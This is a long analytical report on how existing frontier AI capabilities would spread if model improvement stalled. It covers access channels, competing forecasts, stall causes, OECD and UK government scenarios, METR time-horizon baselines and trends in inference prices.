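# If Frontier AI Stopped Improving: How Existing Capabilities Would Spread, and With What Effect

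## What it means for AI development to stall while AI use spreads

General-purpose AI models can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long pieces of work on a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the current ones, according to *The twilight of the chatbots*, a June 2026 issue of Wharton professor Ethan Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing. Users have grown used to a better model arriving every few months. Mollick told readers of a 2024 book that they were using the worst AI they would ever use, and Mollick (2026), in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, reported in October that this had remained true ever since.

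A stall is a period in which frontier models stop getting more capable, whatever the cause, while existing models stay in use. The cause might be technical, financial or a government order. Few people expect AI to go away if this happens. In his newest book, quoted in Business Today's *ChatGPT made homework easier, but grades fell 17%*, Mollick writes that crashes, technical obstacles or governments might slow the advance, but that AI is already too useful and widespread to disappear. Diffusion, the spread of an existing capability to more users, uses, organisations and countries, would continue. Analysts have given less attention to how far diffusion alone would take AI, and how it would affect the economy and security, than to the separate question of how good AI will eventually get.

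### Capability and use

The capability of the best model can change independently of how people use a given capability. Tests measure capability. In March 2026, Mollick's *The Shape of the Thing* noted that the best models scored 94% on a set of hard science questions, on which graduate students using Google scored about 70% in their own fields. It also observed that remarkably little had changed in most organisations.

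Use is harder to measure, partly because many people try a tool without coming to rely on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most of them used it seldom, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts newsletter article on the pace of AI's effects, takes both numbers from the same study. Counting users therefore makes diffusion look much further along than counting hours does.

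Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, divides the path from laboratory to economy more finely. His July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), describes four stages: capabilities improve, companies build products on them, early adopters learn to use the products, and whole organisations and industries adapt. A stall halts only the first stage. Narayanan expects the last to take decades, and the main evidence is historical. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric ones but left the belts and gears in place, and gained little. The gains came some 40 years later, after owners had worked out that they could bring power to any spot on the floor and rearrange the factory around the assembly line. The analogy may overstate the delay for AI, since an office can try a new tool without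 rebuilding anything, but it shows that a technology can keep changing an economy long after the underlying invention has stabilised.

Mollick calls the gap between what models can do and what people do with them "capability overhang". *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) offers a series of personal projects as evidence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned a text-only adventure game from 1977 into a playable 3D one. It also made an animated film trailer with Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program that Mollick had not known it could operate. An expert chose these projects and caught the mistakes, so they are weak evidence of what an average office would get. But they do suggest that some existing capabilities have yet to be discovered, let alone adopted.

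The overhang grows as new models arrive and shrinks as their use spreads. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) therefore concludes that a slower frontier would be strategically useful to the leading AI companies, because it would give them time to reduce the overhangs that their own advances create.

The distinction also helps in reading forecasts. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* compares Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction of 10% to 20% unemployment with a Goldman Sachs estimate that unemployment will rise about half a percentage point during the transition. It attributes the gap to disagreements over how capable AI will become and how quickly it will spread. A stall scenario holds capability fixed, so a forecast that relies on much better models arriving in 2028 cannot be reused without removing their effect. Most published forecasts do not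 separate the effects of better models from those of wider use.

### Three ways a model reaches a small accounting firm

A firm of eight accountants, with no programmers, might keep the books and prepare the tax returns of local shops and builders. Such a firm can get an AI model as an online service, as a download, or inside a finished product.

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and practice problems through it and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the output is good. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Running a trained model to get work out of it is called inference. The accountants are using inference when they give a model a client's bank statement and ask it to sort the payments into categories. Inference doesn't change the weights, so the model doesn't wear out with use, but it also doesn't learn from the firm's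 work.

**Online services.** The firm can subscribe to a chat service or have its bookkeeping software send requests through an API, an interface that lets software use a model on someone else's computers, usually for a fee. The most capable models are available only in these ways. They are closed models, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and customers see only the output. This channel doesn't need a new frontier model, because the developer already has the weights, and serving another accounting firm takes chips and electricity. But the developer must keep the service running at a price the firm will pay and continue to permit the firm's use.

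**Downloadable models.** The firm can instead download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, and have a local contractor install it on an office computer. Client records then never leave the building. The contractor could also post-train the model, which means training the finished model further for a particular kind of work, in this case using the firm's own past returns. In June 2026 the open-weight models closest to the frontier all came from China. One Useful Thing estimated that they typically trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. They were cheap to run, but sometimes did worse in practice than their test scores implied.

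This channel would stay open during a stall, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded, and developers who are behind can keep improving their models until they reach the frontier. One way to do this is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, a developer might collect a frontier model's answers to a hundred thousand bookkeeping questions and train a smaller model to give the same answers.

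**Finished products.** Most likely, the firm will instead get a model as part of its tax software when it renews. The software company will have chosen the model and built a harness around it, which is the software that gives a model its tools, memory, instructions and checks. Here the harness might fetch the client's files, supply a calculator and this year's tax tables, keep notes from last year's return, and hold the finished form until an accountant approves it. Building this is ordinary software work, which can continue for years on an unchanged model. Plenty of that work seems to remain. Mollick wrote in the subtitle of a March 2026 post that people often lack the tools for a job even when the AI is capable enough.

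These channels overlap, since the tax software must reach a model through an API or run a downloaded one. An analyst who adds up the users of each channel will count the firm twice. It is safer to count the firm once, by the product it uses, and to record separately which model that product depends on, because this determines how the firm would be affected if a developer raised its price or withdrew the service.

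### Would existing models be enough?

Mollick wrote on X in March 2026 that even if AI development stopped right then, the technology would transform "a substantial portion of white collar work", much of it beyond recognition. Mollick allowed five to ten years for this, while people in different industries worked out how to use the models despite their limitations. gentic.news' *The AI Plateau* (2026) reproduces the remark in full.

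The claim is a judgement, with no estimate behind the word "substantial". *The Present Future*, a 2024 issue of Mollick's newsletter, already said that years of change would follow if development stopped that day. It was referring to GPT-4-class models, which are now several generations old. The claim has survived since then because unused capability kept growing. Its survival doesn't directly support the 2026 version, because nobody has observed the stall it describes.

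Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, holds roughly the opposite view. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel guessed that if progress stopped then, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Patel argues that a human assistant improves over six months by noticing mistakes and picking up an employer's preferences, whereas a model starts each session with the abilities it had when its developer released it. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one failed attempt and giving written notes to the next. After spending over a hundred hours building small tools for the podcast, Patel rated the models five out of ten at tasks such as tidying transcripts, and still hired people to do them.

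Six months later Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, went further and called slow diffusion an excuse. Firms hire people all the time, and a skilled immigrant can be useful in a new country almost at once. Software that could do the same work would spread faster still, because it could read all of a company's files in minutes. On this view, the low use of AI outside programming shows that the models are not good enough.

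Patel and Mollick give different explanations for why AI models score highly on tests but have changed little in most organisations. Patel's inference seems sound for an AI that could replace a worker outright, but it is weaker for existing models. If these models are very good at some tasks but cannot learn a job, a firm has to rearrange its work to profit from them. That is slow, so one would expect low use in that case too.

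Some early evidence has begun to appear from the places where AI adoption meets the least friction. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports that executives at several large companies described a few teams of two or three people who had become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, while the rest of the company had not. These are executives' impressions, and gains that large deserve suspicion. But if the executives are even partly right, the model's capabilities are no longer the main limit on productivity gains in those companies.

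The disagreement is partly about wording. Mollick spoke of work being transformed and Patel of employment disappearing, and a job can change completely without anyone losing it. Even a 15% loss of white-collar employment, well below Patel's limit of 25%, would be very large. The two also judged different models. Patel wrote about the systems of 2025, and by September 2026 Mollick considered GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 able to do weeks of human work reliably when someone guided them and gave them a good harness. Patel's limit should therefore not be applied to a stall that begins in December 2026.

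People also meant different things by a stall. Patel was answering Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who had said on the podcast that even if progress stalled, white-collar tasks would be automated within five years, because it is fairly easy to collect data on them. Using that data requires more training, so Bricken's stall still includes post-training. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply to Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, thought that a little more training would probably fix the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned such training into an easy-to-use product. But like Patel, he doubted that white-collar work would be automated on a massive scale without further progress.

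Reliability is the other reason for doubt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, measuring how often they succeeded and how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely they behaved. Two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Models gave different results on repeated runs, did worse when the researchers reworded a request, and often failed to predict when they were likely to succeed. The paper does not cover models released since then.

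Suppose the accounting firm's model prepares a tax return in eight steps and gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all eight right on about 66% of returns. At 99% accuracy per step, that rises to 92%. With the weaker model, about a third of returns contain an error, and nothing marks which ones, so an accountant has to check them all. If a return used to take three hours, checking takes 20 minutes, and fixing a faulty return takes another hour, the average is now about 40 minutes, and the firm saves more than three-quarters of its time. If checking a return properly takes as long as preparing it, the firm saves nothing. These figures are invented, but they show that a model's usefulness depends as much on the time needed to catch its errors as on its error rate. Better products can reduce that time during a stall.

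A broader measurement supports the same middle position. IBM's *AI’s advance is steady, not sudden, study finds* describes an MIT study of more than 17,000 evaluations of AI systems on text-based tasks from across the American labour market. The models did a minimally sufficient job on roughly half to three-quarters of the tasks with no human editing. That is enough to make existing models important, but minimally sufficient work falls some way short of what a client expects from an accountant. The study also projects success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029 if trends continue. People often assume a stall but keep this projection, which is a mistake because those trends would not continue in a stall.

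### The questions an analyst has to answer

Estimating the effects of a stall means answering nine questions. Their order matters because most of the answers are needed to answer later questions.

1. What exactly has stopped, and what carries on? Bricken's stall and Mollick's give different forecasts from the same models.
2. Who can use the existing capability through online services, given the price, the available computing capacity and the developers' permission?
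3. How soon will others be able to download or build an equal model?
4. How much more can better products get out of models that no longer improve?
5. How fast will people and organisations take them up, counted in real work and not in accounts opened?
6. What will that do to output and productivity?
7. Which workers, AI companies and countries gain, and which lose?
8. What happens to security when a dangerous capability stays fixed but more and more people have it?
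9. How likely is a stall in the first place? There are serious reasons to doubt that one is coming. The answer does not change any of the estimates above it, only how much weight to give them.

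## Deciding what has stopped and what carries on

"AI stalls" can describe different situations. Researchers might run out of ideas while chip factories work at full capacity, or a war might close the factories and leave researchers unable to test the many ideas they have. The best model could be equally good in both cases, but its price and the number of people able to use it would differ. Before estimating anything else, an analyst therefore has to settle why the frontier stopped, which activities continue, and the date from which capability stays level.

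### Four causes

The entries in this table are judgements about the first two or three years of a stall.

| Cause | Chip production | Price cuts | Post-training | Open-weight releases | New products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical ceiling | Continues while demand for AI grows | Continue | Continues, with gains on particular kinds of work | Continue and catch up | Continue |
| Collapse of investment | Shrinks as orders fall | Uncertain | Continues on smaller budgets | Fewer, unless governments or large firms pay | Continue where customers pay |
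| Break in chip supply | Falls sharply, at least for some countries | Only from better software, and scarcity may outweigh them | Competes with customers for chips | Continue, with more demand for small models | Continue, often on cheaper models |
| Deliberate pause | Depends on whether the rules limit chips | Continue | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules | Continue |

A stop caused by a technical ceiling would leave more in place than one with any other cause. Developers would get no better models by spending more on training, so they would have reason to move their money and chips to serving customers. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, describes how this might happen. Making models larger might stop improving them, or training in step-by-step reasoning might help only in fields such as mathematics, where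 a computer can check the answer. An analyst who assumes this cause would also expect the gap between developers to shrink, as those behind reach the same ceiling.

Even if general ability stops improving, models can still get better at particular kinds of work. Hobbs and colleagues describe two versions of their stall scenario. In the first, models improve at coding and mathematics but cannot link tasks into longer projects. In the second, they get better at monitoring their own progress and can do simple computer tasks with acceptable reliability. Both versions assume that post-training continues.

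A collapse of investment would hit large training runs first, because they cost a great deal before they earn anything. Hobbs and colleagues report that the cost of the computing used to train frontier models rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. Few companies could sustain that growth without outside money. But the existing data centres would remain, and their owners would want customers. Idle chips would push prices down, while the end of any investor-funded discounts would push them up. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, describes five futures. In one of them, Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 destroys many start-ups, but the large technology companies survive, and frontier developers put more effort into turning existing models into products.

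Export controls or a conflict in East Asia might interrupt the supply of chips. Installed chips would keep working, but developers would have to divide them between training and paying customers. Better software could still make AI cheaper. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023, while hardware performance per dollar improved by about 30% a year. Over two years, those rates would give an eightfold gain from software and a 1.7-fold gain from hardware. The software gains may not continue at that rate after an interruption, because researchers disagree about whether they depend on a growing supply of computing. The software figure also covers only training, and the cost of running a model can fall at a different rate.

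Researchers with a fixed stock of chips can still find better training methods and produce a better model, so a break in chip supply or a collapse in investment would slow frontier progress without necessarily stopping it. For either one to stop progress completely, the analyst must assume something more, such as that serving customers takes up all the remaining chips.

The cause also matters to people who never think about the frontier, because the capability available to them can fall while the frontier stays level. After a technical ceiling, a small accounting firm's tax software would probably get better and cheaper each year. After a chip break, the software company might ration its best model or switch to a smaller one, and the accountants would find more errors in their draft returns.

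### What a pause would leave allowed

A deliberate pause stops only what its rules forbid, so the analyst has to specify those rules. One definition from September 2026 stops or heavily slows frontier training and leaves most other work alone. It assumes that anyone can download a model as good as Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Astra, either because those weights become available at the start or because an open-weight model reaches that level within a year. Developers may keep improving harnesses, APIs and data centre efficiency, and companies may reorganise their work around the models. A team may also retrain a model each year with limited computing, perhaps a hundredth of what its original training took. The analyst then estimates how much economic growth and capability is lost to the pause over one year, five years or longer.

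The retraining allowance would give every team a hundredth of a frontier model's training computing each year. Hobbs and colleagues note that each generation of OpenAI's main models used about 100 times more computing than the one before, so the allowance is about what it took to train the previous generation. Teams could also do more with it as methods improved. If the computing needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, it would fall a hundredfold in about four and a half years. A team could then train a model as good as the original frontier model from scratch within its allowance, and later a better one. Under these rules, forecasters can treat capability as roughly flat over one year but not over five, unless regulators keep lowering the limit.

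Releasing the weights at the start is a change separate from the pause, and it has large effects. Others can obtain an equal model immediately, and the developer can no longer deny it to dangerous customers. To isolate the effect of the pause, an analyst should work through the case with and without the release.

Some people favour a narrower pause covering only AI that improves AI. It would forbid using AI for AI research, chip design and the programming behind them, as well as training models in the general strategic skills that long projects demand. Models for biology, materials science or mathematics could keep improving. Supporters argue that this might even speed up useful technology in the short run. Models are good at tasks for which developers have built data and practice exercises, and the leading companies now put enormous resources into exercises in AI research and long programming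 projects. If the rules banned that work, the money and chips could go to other fields. The companies would also have less reason to cheat, because they would keep a profitable business.

One supporter guesses that spending a whole frontier training budget on biology would improve a model's biological capabilities by a factor of 10 to 100. No experiment supports this range, and it is unclear what a tenfold improvement would mean. There is better support for the premise that skills stay fairly specific to their field. Hobbs and colleagues report that gains from reasoning training seem to carry over to other fields less than gains from earlier kinds of training did. This makes it less likely that a biology model would accidentally become good at AI research. It also means that developers would have to pay for progress in each field separately.

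Supporters of a selective pause concede that it would be hard to enforce. Because it restricts the purpose of training, inspectors would have to keep checking which data and exercises go into each large run, whereas a ban on very large computing facilities is hard to evade. A developer could claim that exercises in machine learning help a model with biology, and end up with a model that can do AI research. Ordinary programming poses a similar problem, since a model that can write tax software can also write software for training models. Forecasters should therefore not treat a selective pause as a general stall, because drug discovery might speed up under it and AI research might only slow down.

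### The OECD's stalled 2030

In the scenario that Hobbs and colleagues call Progress Stalls, frontier capability levels off soon after 2025, and the best models of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Adoption continues as developers make the models easier to use and build them into more applications. The models still produce false information, lose track of long tasks and need people to give instructions and check the results. On the OECD's scale, where 5 means human-level performance, they still score 2 or 3 on each of nine abilities. The paper compares this to passenger aircraft, which became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. The comparison suits diffusion well because air travel kept growing for decades afterwards.

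The paper also gives indicative task lengths. Each is the time an expert would need for a task that the model completes in about half of its attempts, except for driving, where the figure is how long a car can go without human intervention.

| Kind of task | Best observed in 2025 | Stalled 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions | 741 minutes | 1 day |
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 4 hours |
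| Difficult mathematics | 119 minutes | 3 hours |
| Driving without intervention | 93 minutes | 3 hours |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes |

Hobbs and colleagues got the 2030 figures by doubling the observed ones, apparently rounding down. The "1 day" for science questions means about 24 hours of work, or three working days. Because of the doubling, the scenario includes a little more progress before the stall. For software, they estimate this as about six months of progress at the existing rate.

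*Progress Stalls* allows for technical limits, a loss of investment, public caution and government policy as causes. Its main weakness is that it describes only one resulting world for all of them. It therefore cannot show how prices or access would differ if progress stopped because of a technical ceiling rather than a shortage of chips. It also assigns no probabilities to its scenarios.

### Two British scenarios with the same capability

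The Government Office for Science separates capability from its consequences more clearly. It scored each of its scenarios from 1 to 5 on six scales. Two scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, have the same capability score but differ on every other scale.

| Scale | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 |
| Distribution and access to models | 3 | 5 |
| Security | 4 | 2 |
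| Adoption | 1 | 3 |
| Replacement of workers | 1 | 3 |
| International cooperation | 3 | 2 |

In both scenarios, progress slows after 2028 but does not stop. In Slow Burn, the causes are scarce computing, the limits of current model designs and a shortage of good data on specialised work. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Even the lowest capability score, 1, stands for models substantially more capable than those of 2026. These models write nearly all code and do well-defined tasks about as well as a competent human assistant, but skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work.

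Much of the difference between the scenarios comes from who can obtain good models and how much autonomy firms give those models. In Open Frontier, a shortage of computing power limits use of the best closed models, so businesses turn to open-weight models that perform almost as well and need less computing power. They adapt these models cheaply and often let them act with considerable autonomy. Productivity rises, and the most exposed industries lay off junior staff and some middle managers. But attackers can also adapt open-weight models and remove their safeguards. These models are also harder for everyone to monitor, and offence generally outpaces defence.

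In Slow Burn, public opposition, legal liability, unreliable models and slow-moving organisations keep adoption low, even though AI is affordable there too because developers compete on price. Firms use AI widely but seldom give it much access or autonomy. Job losses stay mostly among junior workers who do routine tasks, and defenders generally keep up with attackers.

These scenarios illustrate that a capability forecast does not determine an economic or security forecast, but they do not measure how much each factor matters. The Government Office for Science chose combinations of scores that experts considered coherent and usefully different, so the job losses were assumed rather than calculated. It also changed access to models and firms' caution together. An analyst could separate their effects by adding a third case with excellent open-weight models and firms as cautious as in Slow Burn.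 That case might combine poor security with small economic gains, which neither British scenario does.

### Setting the baseline at December 2026

The most common mistake in this kind of work is to start from out-of-date capabilities. In the OECD's scenario where progress stalls, models can finish four-hour software tasks in 2030. The OECD paper, by Hobbs and colleagues, came out in February 2026 and used evidence up to October 2025. According to the Government Office for Science, real models had reached 12 hours by the month the paper was published. If the two figures are comparable, real models had already passed the scenario's 2030 level by then.

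They are broadly comparable, since both rest on work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and both refer to software tasks at a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A 12-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model spends on it, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

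The OECD figure is a projection that doubles the result for OpenAI's GPT-5, 2 hours and 17 minutes. (Elsewhere the paper gives that result as 217 minutes, apparently a misreading, but the projection uses the right number.) METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives GPT-5 about three hours on METR's chart as of April. Doubling that would give a stalled horizon of about six hours.

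The 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that even the new set contained relatively few tasks too hard for the latest models. In March, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the Opus 4.6 estimate by 40%, which would bring it to about seven hours. Correcting errors in the human completion times might lower the estimates for frontier models by roughly another 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. With both corrections, the horizon would be about five hours. The February result alone therefore does not prove that models had passed the OECD's stalled level.

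*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, reports a time horizon of four hours at an 80% success rate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Hobbs and colleagues put GPT-5 at 26 minutes on that stricter measure, and even doubling it gives only 52 minutes. The change in METR's tasks is very unlikely to account for such a large difference. A forecaster who uses the OECD's stalled scenario for 2030 today is therefore assuming that AI will be less capable than it already is.

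Time horizons, however, are better for ranking models than for judging how far apart they are. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for them than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

A single number would not be enough for December 2026 either. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has estimated from Anthropic's capability index that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* contrasts this with real work inside AI companies, where models could complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with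 an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

Part of this gap comes from the success rate. The essay's ratios imply that METR's measure would give about six to nine hours at 80%, so Todd's 30 to 40 hours is probably a 50% figure. Another part arises because METR times professionals who are new to each project, and someone who knows the work well might finish up to ten times faster. After allowing for both, the benchmark figure is still three or four times the workplace figure. The essay attributes the gap to how messy real work is.

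METR's latest tests also show that ability varies with the kind of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential improvement on some abilities and weaker results on work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

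The right baseline therefore depends on the question. The long benchmark horizons are more relevant to an attacker looking for software flaws, because a computer can often check whether an attack has worked. The workplace figures are a better guide to how much an office could delegate without close review, although they come from technical work at two AI companies and may not fit an accounting firm.

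### Released and unreleased models

A baseline also has to distinguish the models people can use from stronger ones that developers have not released. METR spent 11 weeks examining AI development at Anthropic. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it saw test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had used. Outsiders have only a partial picture of how much better these models are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

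If all frontier training stopped today, users would still see improvement as developers released models they had already trained, and might reasonably conclude that no stall had begun. Conversely, if a developer kept its best models for its own research while training better ones, the public would think progress had stalled when it had not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* found that one could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos, but that this argument no longer worked once internal models were included.

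Suppose the best released model has a time horizon of 35 hours and an unreleased one is six months ahead. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. At that rate, the unreleased model would be one and a half doublings ahead, with a horizon of about 100 hours. Releasing it would almost triple the length of task available to users without any new training. The six-month lead is invented, but the example shows why released capability may stall later than training.

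The cause of the stall affects whether developers release these models. A developer short of money has a strong reason to sell its best model. If chip supply were interrupted, a developer might lack the capacity to serve its best model to many customers. The rules of a pause would have to specify whether developers may release models they have already trained. Economic estimates can reasonably start from the models on sale in December 2026 and add any later release as a separate event with its own date. Security estimates also have to include the unreleased models, since someone could steal one before its developer releases it.

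## Estimating access through online services: price, capacity and permission

For online services, price gets more attention than capacity or permission. Estimates of how fast prices fall range from about 40% a year to 900-fold a year, and much of that difference comes from measuring different prices.

### Tokens, tasks and scores

Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. Token prices are easy to look up, and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. But the models included in the median changed over that period, and so did the number of tokens they use.

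The price per task also depends on how many tokens the task takes. Suppose an accounting firm pays $10 per million tokens for an old model, which uses 100,000 tokens to reconcile a client's books, so the job costs $1. A new model costs $2 per million tokens but reasons at length and uses a million, so the same job costs $2. The firm pays twice as much even though the token price has fallen by 80%. Failed attempts add to the cost. If the model succeeds half the time and the firm can tell when it has failed, each finished job costs, on average, twice the price of an attempt.

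In July 2026, METR defined the price to reach a given score as the smallest expenditure at which a model reaches it. This measure holds quality fixed, and it doesn't exist for a model that cannot reach the score at any expense. It is the right price to project in a stall, because capability is assumed to stay level, but the projection covers only jobs that some existing model can already do.

### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

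In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated this price for three tests: hard science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (a mock AIME exam) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified). They took past token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models, using the cheapest provider of each model. They multiplied those prices by the number of tokens each model used on the test. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and include 138 prices for 93 models on the science test, but only 21 prices for 19 models on the software test.

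To each test they fitted an equation of this form:

ln(cost) = a + b × ln(score / (1 − score)) + c × time

The middle term accounts for the higher cost of better models. With time in years, the cost of a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−c) each year, so a c of −1.67 means a 5.3-fold annual fall. The main estimates exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, since a buyer who compared the two would not choose it.

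Prices fell 5.3-fold a year on science questions (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on mathematics (5.3 to 26). On software they fell 4.7-fold, but the interval is 0.7 to 32, so prices may have risen. Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. An older estimate from the research group Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on science questions. It used the price per token instead of the price of a whole test run, so it didn't count the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

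Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall, using 21,024 posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and a quality scale built from test scores. The price of any one model fell by about 7% a year. After accounting for the better models that came on sale, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task fell. Test scores may overstate the quality of newer models. When Zhu removed six reference points that might have leaked into training data, the estimated fall shrank sharply under two of the methods for handling measurement error.

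The two results probably differ mainly because Gundlach and colleagues followed the cheapest model at each level, while Zhu's index covers the models on sale more generally. When Gundlach and colleagues kept every open-weight model in their science sample, including those that were poor value, their estimate dropped to 1.2-fold a year. A tax software company that tests each cheap new model and switches will see something closer to the fast rate, while one that keeps the same model for years should expect the 7%.

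### Whether high running costs persist

Although the price of a given capability fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, depending on the test. Much of the progress on science questions came from spending more on each question. Among the best-value models, science scores rose only about half as fast once the researchers held cost constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on mathematics and software. The science result is also somewhat uncertain, because allowing for cost made no difference among the seven record-setting models alone, though seven is a very small sample.

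The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that inference costs, the costs of running a model, will be a lasting burden. In his argument, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, helps largely by enabling the model to make good use of longer outputs. These add to the cost of every use, whereas a developer pays for training only once. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but argues that the burden at any given level of capability is short-lived. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

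Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disagreed with Ord about the frontier as well. It found that the cost of using a model, relative to the cost of a person doing the same task, had not risen across successive frontier models. Even with spending per task capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could do doubled about every three months.

Ord's argument matters less in a stall, whether or not he is right about the frontier, because the record stops moving and nobody has to pay more to keep up with it. The policy writer Leicht warns in *Cut Off* that efficiency gains will make Mythos cheap next year but will not make Mythos 2 cheaper than Mythos. This warning also matters less in a stall, because there would be no Mythos 2. Falling prices would let users buy more reasoning from existing models. If prices fell fivefold each year, a fixed budget would buy 25 times as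 much reasoning after two years, and results on that budget would keep improving until extra reasoning stopped helping.

Epoch AI also gave reasons why the fall might slow. Models below a certain size may be unable to act as capable general agents, however well they are distilled from larger ones. Distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A forecast for messy office work should therefore assume a slower fall than the benchmarks imply.

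### Which parts of the fall survive a stall

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the price of an open-weight model stays close to the cost of running it, because anyone can offer the model. This assumption let them separate the effects of competition from those of technical improvement. The factors below follow from their estimates and multiply to the total, apart from rounding.

| Source of the yearly fall | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
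|---|---|---|
| Competition between sellers | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms, including distillation | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The hardware factor assumes that costs fall by 30% a year. But the source Gundlach and colleagues cite describes a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, which is equivalent to costs falling by about 23%, so algorithms' share may be slightly larger.

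Competition is the source of price declines least likely to last because, as Gundlach and colleagues explained in an earlier analysis, it stops lowering prices once they reach the competitive level. That analysis also separated two kinds of technical gain. Some methods, such as distillation, let a smaller model do the same work. Others make a model of a given size cheaper to run, for example by using a small model to predict the next few tokens and the large one to check them together. These serving methods mostly don't require retraining the main model. Distillation does require training, and if frontier models stop improving, the smaller models trained to imitate them will at some point have little left to gain. No published estimate shows how much of the threefold algorithmic gain comes from distillation.

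After a technical ceiling, hardware and algorithms would both keep improving. A reasonable starting estimate is that together they would cut prices about 4.5-fold a year, though the decline would probably slow. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest band of scores on science questions fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest band. One explanation is that developers find the easy savings soon after a level of capability first appears. If so, further savings would become harder to find as frontier capabilities got older. If prices fell tenfold in the first year and threefold in the second, a $100 task would cost about $3 after two years.

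If investment collapsed, prices in the first year would be hard to predict, because idle chips would push them down while the end of discounts pushed them up. After that, hardware gains would shrink as fewer new chips arrived, and algorithms would improve more slowly because research budgets would be smaller.

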